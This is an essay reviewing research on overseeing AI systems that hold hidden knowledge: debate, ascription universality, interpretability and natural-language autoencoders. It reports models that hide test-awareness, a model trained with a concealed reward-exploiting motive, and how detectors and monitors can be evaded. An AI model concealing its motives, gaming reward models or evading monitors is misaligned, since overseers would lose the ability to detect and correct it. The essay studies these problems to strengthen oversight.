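The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of a natural latent. You can work it out from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you no more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of the AI's hidden variables, whatever they are, as long as those variables also satisfy mediation. Those variables must then account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share, including Λ. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so Λ has to be computable from each.

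This suggests that many everyday concepts could be translated into a strange ontology. Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and researchers find familiar concepts inside neural networks.

But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it easily. Hidden tampering also weakens the guarantee. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the footage from two cameras, and the diamond is missing in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which both cameras show it. When both show it, each camera's footage leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. The theorem allows small average errors like this, so it would still apply if the AI's only hidden variable was the footage from one camera, which contains no information about the hidden thefts.

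Ontology mismatch also makes it harder to say what the AI knew. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and they ask what would count as an honest answer to a question that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. If the diamond's location is a simple function of what the AI represents, the AI plausibly knows where the diamond is. If working out the location takes an enormous calculation that the AI never performs, then by the stronger internal criterion it doesn't know, and the loss is a mistake. Extreme mismatch therefore might not refute the third premise, since there would be no knowledge for the overseers to miss. The objection is strongest between these two cases, where the AI tracks the theft and uses that information, but in a form that people can't connect to their own idea of a diamond.

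### Two meanings of "in principle"

Shah and colleagues write that amplified oversight, combined with training on a wide enough range of situations, could be "a sufficient solution in principle", though they expect gaps in practice. "In principle" could mean with unlimited computing, or with only a little more computing than it took to train the predictor. Christiano and colleagues require the second. They also require the safe system to run about as fast as the original and do its main task about as well. Otherwise, developers would have a commercial reason to build the unsafe version.

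| Objection | With unlimited computing | With little more than the predictor's training took |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter can pass by reasoning thoroughly with the ideas people already have | Assistants can teach people new ideas | Assistants can teach only some of them |
| Gradient descent may learn more cheaply than assistants can explain | No longer matters | Still applies |
| The best model may lack human concepts | Unresolved | Still applies |
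| The evaluator may make mistakes outside training | Goes away only if the evaluator is never wrong | Still applies |

With unlimited computing, the assistants could keep explaining until people had learned everything the predictor knew, provided that people can eventually understand all of it. A developer with a limited budget can't rely on that. The cost objection is more serious the more explaining costs relative to training. In the example above, explaining costs five times as much as training, so a developer willing to spend six times the training cost could pay for both.

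Unlimited computing would help less with ontology mismatch. The Center's researchers say they would accept a procedure that people could carry out as a team or through a very large debate, even if it took more time than anyone would ever have, but they still don't have one. With more computing, people could examine more ways of matching the AI's concepts to their own, but they still wouldn't know which match was right.

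A footnote in the report also hints that debate could not replace an honest reporter. It describes a hypothetical debate between two AI systems over which of two people someone should trust to make later decisions. Each debater eventually has to justify its claims about what would happen by questioning the predictor through a reporter, so the debate can be no more reliable than the reporter's answers.

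### An overseer who is at least as well informed

In an earlier post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what the third premise requires. Let C be any computation, such as training a neural network and then running it on a new input. Let A be an overseer that answers questions, such as a debate and its judge. Christiano calls A *ascription universal* if, for every C, A's beliefs are at least as good as any that a reasonable procedure would ascribe to C.

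We find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but Christiano allows many ways to find out what C believes. We could ask C directly. We could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out which beliefs would explain its moves. We could also look at what a program's behavior depends on. If it outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we might say it knows the number is prime.

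This avoids having to decide what a system "really" knows, because the overseer has to match the knowledge that every reasonable answer attributes to it. If questioning suggests that the vault's AI knows only about the camera, while its activations suggest that it also knows about the diamond, the overseer has to be well informed about both. Absurd answers don't make the overseer's task harder. Someone could say that an adding machine has opinions about what pleases God, but the overseer could easily match those opinions because they would carry no real information.

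Christiano excludes procedures that do the hard work themselves, as a probe would if it factored 8,633 for a network that had only stored the number. But his post defines "reasonable" only informally and by example, so the problem of how much the probe may compute comes up here too.

It is also hard to define "at least as good". The overseer can't be more accurate about everything, because even true information can make a particular belief worse. Learning that a power line is overdue for maintenance should raise anyone's estimate that it will fail, including when the line happens to hold. Christiano therefore judges both sets of beliefs from a third point of view, which could be ours. Write 𝔼 for our expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

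𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

If the overseer dominates the grid controller, then whatever we learn about their beliefs, our estimate of X is the estimate we expect the overseer to have. For example, let X be 1 if a power line fails and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose we learn that the overseer gives failure a 10% chance while the controller's ascribed beliefs give it 90%. Our own estimate is still 10%. If the controller's 90% raised our estimate, we would be treating the controller as having information that the overseer lacked.

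No single overseer could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's power grow with C's, ideally staying only slightly greater. In an idealized version, the debaters play perfectly and the length of the debate depends on how complex C is. In a practical version, the overseer can also use C as a hint. For example, the debaters might share C's weights and activations throughout its training, or people might examine C with interpretability tools. All the practical versions in the post go beyond asking C questions, because they give the overseer some access to C's training or internals, but Christiano thought none of them would plausibly be universal without further ideas.

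### Which systems are hard to match?

In the first few kinds of system the post considers, C searches for a program that answered past questions correctly, then applies that program to new questions.

Deduction is the easiest case. The program might reason from the rules of poker and the fact that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. An overseer with the same training data can check that these assumptions explain the data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the same reasoning.

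A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation arguably contains beliefs about them, but nothing in it is labeled "Alice". The overseer must find a hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the simulation, because a simulation that correctly answers questions about people must already contain part of the connection. Ontology mismatch casts doubt on this.

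In the strangest example, the program predicts whether the stock market will rise by finding a large table of numbers that maximizes a mathematical quantity within a set of constraints, then reading its prediction from one entry. The overseer can easily learn that this entry is reliable. But the other entries may also contain information about the world, and there may be no understandable argument for why the method works. Christiano suggests looking for an interpretation of the table that explains both its constraints and its successful predictions. If one simple interpretation explained both, the overseer would have a reason to trust what it implied about the other entries. Christiano calls this discussion speculative.

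Christiano was more optimistic about an AI that designs a new method of reasoning and has good reasons to trust it, even if the method has no long record of success. An overseer who understood those reasons could trust the method too. He worried more about opaque programs that "just work". Trained neural networks are often programs of this kind.

### Criticisms of the definition

The definition depends heavily on whose point of view 𝔼 represents. An overseer is universal from our point of view only if we trust it about everything, so it must know every fact we know. One reader of *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out that an overseer fails this requirement if we have just thought of a random number, because it wouldn't know the number. Christiano agrees that a debate judged by Alice is not universal for someone who knows things Alice doesn't.

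Judging the overseer from a less informed point of view might hide real dangers. Someone who knew no chemistry might think an overseer knew everything relevant about a new compound, even if the overseer had missed a danger that would be obvious to a chemist. Christiano thought a favorable judgment from this point of view would still be reassuring. He hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but saw no immediate way to find one.

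Another reader objected that we can't infer a system's beliefs from its outputs without assuming something about how rational it is. A chess program that loses its queen may have misjudged the position, or it may have been trying to lose. Christiano answers that we don't need to pick one interpretation, because the overseer must match all the reasonable ones. This is a good answer, but it depends even more on what counts as "reasonable".

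An overseer can meet the condition without deserving our trust, because the condition requires only that we expect the overseer to be better informed. Christiano accepts this, because AI safety is a response to reasons for expecting harm. If a universal overseer can't tell that a system is plotting something, then from our point of view the plotting is no evidence about whether something bad is about to happen, though the system might still succeed by luck. A bigger problem is that people who trusted a debate too much could regard it as universal, and manipulative rhetoric can change people's verdicts in debates.

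Ascription universality therefore makes the third premise more precise but doesn't show that it is true. Nobody has proved that debate or any other form of amplified oversight meets the condition for the kinds of neural networks that developers train.

### Whether weaker AI would be enough

Amplified oversight might need to work only temporarily. Christiano and colleagues describe a view common among people optimistic about AI safety. On this view, hidden knowledge will eventually be a serious problem with superintelligent systems, but for now developers can limit themselves to weaker AIs whose tasks break down into pieces people understand. Those AIs could then help find a lasting solution, for instance by doing research on making more powerful systems safe. The third premise would have to hold only for the weaker AIs.

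DeepMind's plan is similarly limited to systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. They also suggest using each generation of AI, once aligned, to judge the next.

This is a strong reply to the worst-case argument, because a method that fails on some imaginable predictor may still work on every system developers need in the meantime. But the reply holds only if "weaker" means that overseers can learn what the system represents, and a system's general ability is a poor guide to whether they can. A narrow model that designs proteins might score badly on most tests and still use facts about the body that nobody can explain.

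The Center's researchers also doubt that the safe period would last long enough. They fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. Competition could make this worse if planners that nobody understands turn out to be the most useful. They imagine a factory in Tanzania so complicated that its owners can't tell whether their AIs are using it to build weapons. Shah and colleagues agree that time could be short. They assume that capabilities improve gradually as computing and research increase, but they think AI could speed up its own development, so progress could still be fast in calendar time. The two groups differ mainly over whether to plan for the worst case or for the next few steps.

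Work on the worst case could still help someone who relies on weaker AI. It might show developers when to stop trusting debate, and it would give researchers a better starting point for finding a replacement. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Developers who rely on weaker AI would also need to notice when their systems had become too strong for the method. They may not be able to tell from debate alone, because if neither debater can put a danger into words, the judge would hear the same debate if the danger did not exist.

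## Whether reading the internals would do better

Where debate can't reveal a danger, looking inside the AI might, because an AI that uses information about a danger must represent that information somewhere. People who recommend interpretability for this reason may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that interpretability is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that overseers need it alongside amplified oversight.

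### Classifiers that give identical answers

The best argument that overseers need interpretability comes from a problem that Sam Marks, now at Anthropic, described in 2024. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, are *behaviorally identical* on a set of inputs if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the set. In Marks's problem, only one of two such classifiers reaches its answers the way its developers intended, and an overseer has to decide which one without any labeled example on which they differ. In the strict version, the overseer never sees an input on which they differ. In the relaxed version, the overseer sees such inputs but not the right answers.

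A method that uses only the outputs on the shared data has the same information about both classifiers, so it can't tell them apart better than chance. The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair, since they give the same answers in every easy case.

In a simple test, Marks and several coauthors trained a classifier on short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could get a perfect score by tracking either profession or gender. Its inputs were the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. On a balanced set, with men and women in both jobs, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time. It had mostly learned the wrong distinction, but nobody could have discovered this from its answers on the training data.

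The researchers used *sparse autoencoders* to detect the problem without the balanced set. These networks are trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. The researchers measured how much each feature affected the classifier's answers on the training biographies and kept the 67 with the largest effects. They judged 55 of these to be about gender, and switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the last layer on the original biographies raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on the balanced set.

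A reader objected that the researchers had interpreted the features using general text, which surely mentions some female professors, so they had not solved the strict version. Marks replied that the training biographies would probably have been enough to recognize a feature for female pronouns. The researchers could not rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks thought this far-fetched. Such possibilities could be harder to rule out in larger models with subtler behavior.

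The argument shows that interpretability is necessary only for a fixed set of data. Anyone could have written a biography of a female professor and seen the classifier get it wrong. Overseers need other evidence when nobody can construct a case that would distinguish the two classifiers, such as one involving a method of tampering that no person has thought of. They could then argue that training is unlikely to produce the bad classifier, but Marks considers such arguments far from conclusive. Fine-tuning might also distinguish the two, but it changes the weights and so goes beyond checking outputs.

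Overseers may also need interpretability more as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes remove some of the evidence that overseers have had until now, though they don't prove that questioning will fail.

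### Choosing between rival readings

The argument that interpretability could be enough starts from the requirement that an AI must use a fact to count as knowing it. If every fact the AI uses affects its computation, an overseer who understood the whole computation would know everything the AI knew, as informed oversight requires.

Recent work makes reading a network's internals seem more feasible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for their long-held view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. That evidence included a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the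 network's design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the broader theory as a working hypothesis. In a companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

But even someone who can describe every part of a network has to decide which description is right. Christiano and colleagues argue that this makes reading internals nearly the same problem as training a reporter. Suppose the vault's predictor has one feature for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person watching would think the diamond is there". Both are active in the same easy cases, so an interpreter who names features by the inputs that activate them can't tell them apart, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training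 labels.

The method that worked on the biographies relied on people recognizing features about gender, which is easy. Marks expects this recognition step to "completely fail" when the features to tell apart are "true" and "true according to smart humans". Researchers mostly learned what a feature meant from the inputs that activated it and the outputs it promoted, so they were again studying behavior, only of smaller parts of the network.

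Interpreters could check whether a reading is consistent with the network's other features, much as an examiner checks an AI's answers against each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false story can always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. They also suspect that in some cases, keeping a false story consistent would take less computing than honestly translating a very complicated predictor. They call this argument far from watertight.

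Interpreters who face "nearly the same problem" still have an advantage over examiners who see only outputs. Marks suggests identifying a feature by what the network computes it from and what it affects. A feature for a watcher's opinion should depend on what the camera shows, while a feature for the diamond should also depend on what a thief does out of sight. An interpreter can edit each feature and see which predictions change, which an examiner who sees only outputs can't do. Tigges and colleagues move in this direction by studying what neurons do within circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a computation. But predicting what each edit should do gets harder as the AI's concepts become less like human ones.

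### Showing that deception is absent

An overseer who wants to approve a plan also needs to know that nothing harmful has escaped notice. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability can't reliably show this for highly capable systems. He used to believe that it offered a realistic path to very reliable safeguards. He now thinks people who hold that view apply a double standard, because they correctly distrust an AI's outputs but overlook equally serious problems with reading its internals.

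Some of these problems come from the tools, which miss features and sometimes mislead researchers about what a feature means. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network computes, so they can't measure how much they have missed. Networks seem to contain some tidy structure and a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but isn't sure. Finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would show little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the network is enough to rule one out, or whether it takes 99.99%.

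Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and their tool detects 80% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of deception falls only to about 2%. To get it down to 0.1%, the tool would have to miss fewer than one deceptive model in 100. To confirm that it meets this standard, the overseers would need to test it on a large collection of models known to be deceptive.

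One reader replied that overseers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. This would avoid having to prove a negative, since they would not need to know what was in the remaining 0.1%. Nanda agreed that it might work under a strict enough definition of understanding. With the tools of 2025, however, the part that researchers claimed to understand could still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features. Another reader estimated that the best explanations so far covered 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model that they addressed.

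The newer work on neurons weakens Nanda's complaint about tools, but even with a clear description of each neuron, people may still not know what millions of them do together. Nanda also admits he isn't very confident about future research, especially if many AI systems do it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it could make progress on directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year.

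Interpretability has done better at showing that something is present. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual neurons helped show how. An overseer who only asked these models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

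### Evidence that people will act on

An overseer who finds a danger may still have to convince other people. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince them. Its example is a reporter trained to answer honestly about what an AI expects. The reporter says that an action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, but no one can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. A company would be unlikely to withdraw a valuable product on this basis, even if the reporter had strong theoretical and experimental support.

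Redwood thinks the evidence has to lead, at least in part, to behavior that many people can understand. Reading the internals could help investigators find such behavior, for example by pointing to an input on which the AI does something plainly harmful. They would need to limit the search, since enough searching might make any model look bad. Readings of an AI's reasoning could also persuade people if those readings reliably predicted what the AI did next.

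*To be legible* also accepts that some actions may be so subtle or complex that even a very good debate can't explain to people what is wrong with them. Internals might reveal the danger in these cases, but people would have no behavior they understand to support the finding. A misaligned AI could cause harm through such actions without leaving evidence that would convince a skeptic.

How serious this is depends on the decision. Rejecting one plan out of a thousand is a small loss, so an overseer might do it because of an unexplained alarm. Withdrawing a model is a large loss, and the people who decide whether to do it may never have worked with the tool that raised the alarm. Redwood points out that unexplained evidence would still be useful to employees who trust it, because they could take more precautions or study how to remove the problem. Companies could also commit in advance to act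 on certain readings, which would work like a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment.

Anthropic's reassessment of the 2026 break-ins fits Redwood's prediction fairly well, because Anthropic relied heavily on replays and questions and treated the activation readings as weak support.

### Debaters who can read activations

If neither method is enough alone, overseers could use both, and each might catch what the other misses. Suppose questioning misses 20% of harmful plans and reading the internals misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of harmful plans get past both. If reading the internals also misses every plan that questioning misses, 20% still get through. Nanda therefore values interpretability as one layer of defense among several, which can help even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

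The methods could also work together more closely. Redwood suggests using internals to help debaters explain what is wrong with an action. In the earlier example of the AI that designs protein drugs, a critic with access to its activations might notice that a feature that was strong in past designs that clumped is strong again in the new one. The critic may be unable to explain why the new protein would clump, but it can tell the judge which laboratory test to run, and a failed test is evidence that anyone can understand.

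Reading activations might help with obfuscated arguments too, though it wouldn't reveal the flaw. In the example of the very large number, neither debater's activations contain the divisor. But a judge who could reliably tell from the activations that both debaters know the number isn't prime would have a reason to believe the honest debater's complaint.

A critic rewarded for winning could invent a reading of the internals, just as it could invent a flaw. The judge would need some way to check the reading, for instance by having someone edit the feature and see whether the design changes as the critic predicted. The debaters could then argue about the result of an experiment instead of a list of numbers that the judge can't interpret. Nobody has shown that judges can settle such arguments correctly.

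### Turning activations into text

A judge could follow this kind of evidence more easily if it came in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that produces it without labels from people. One copy of the model under study, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

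1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The two copies first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model might be thinking as it reads a passage. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the text. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text even as the score rose.

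The researchers checked whether the two copies were using a private code by rewording the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The tool's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

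Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that a model suspected it was being tested even when it didn't say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's texts showed such signs in 16% of cases, although Claude never stated the suspicion. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of coding problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but they generally changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or pushed the activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. The tool was less sensitive in a test about blackmail, where its texts showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long answer.

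A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a secret motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind all the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

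The tool's output also includes false claims. For a passage about Korean history, it included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that appeared at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. Running the tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so it is impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

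### A reading or a report

These texts would be evidence under the internal criterion if they were readings of the model's internals. If they are instead reports by a second AI, they belong on the last rung of the ladder of elicitation procedures, and the overseer would need a reason to believe them.

Other tools are easier to classify. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer to show which concepts the model represents. At the other extreme, introspection adapters, introduced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in April 2026, train a model to report behaviors it learned in fine-tuning. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, much like the reporter in the SmartVault.

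| Tool | What it receives | How it produces its output |
|---|---|---|
| J++ lens | An activation | A fixed linear calculation |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A copy of the model writes text that should allow a reconstruction |
| *LatentQA* | Activations and a question | A language model trained on questions and answers |
| Introspection adapter | A question | The model answers about itself |

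Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give some reasons to treat their tool's texts as readings of a model's internals. The verbalizer receives one activation and not the conversation, so it has less to infer from than a model that answers a follow-up question. Nobody asks it a leading question, so it can't guess the answer from the wording. Its reward also doesn't depend on what people believe, which removes the most obvious incentive to become a human simulator.

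But the text still comes from a language model that has its own knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the model might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and earlier experiments found other reporters answering from prior knowledge. In the auditing test, for example, some of the tool's texts named the invented study behind the secret motive, although the tool's training data didn't mention it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the secretive model, so it could already have had information about the study. A tool trained in the same way at a later layer didn't mention the systems' biases as a general phenomenon, which suggests that the text also depended on the activations. A better control would be to start the verbalizer from a model that had never seen the invented documents.

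The texts are probably best treated as reports with an unusual check, which applies to the text as a whole and only weakly to each claim in it. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. A score of 0.8 also leaves a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained, and information about a danger could be in that fifth. A text that doesn't mention a harm is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. The tool may also fail in the same cases as debate, since a fact that a model can't put into words might be just as hard for its copy to describe. A probe might still find such a fact, but only if someone already had labels for it.

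Training a model against any such detector could teach it to conceal what the detector looks for. Anthropic nevertheless uses tools that turn activations into text to build monitors for its models in everyday use. Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, but that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.
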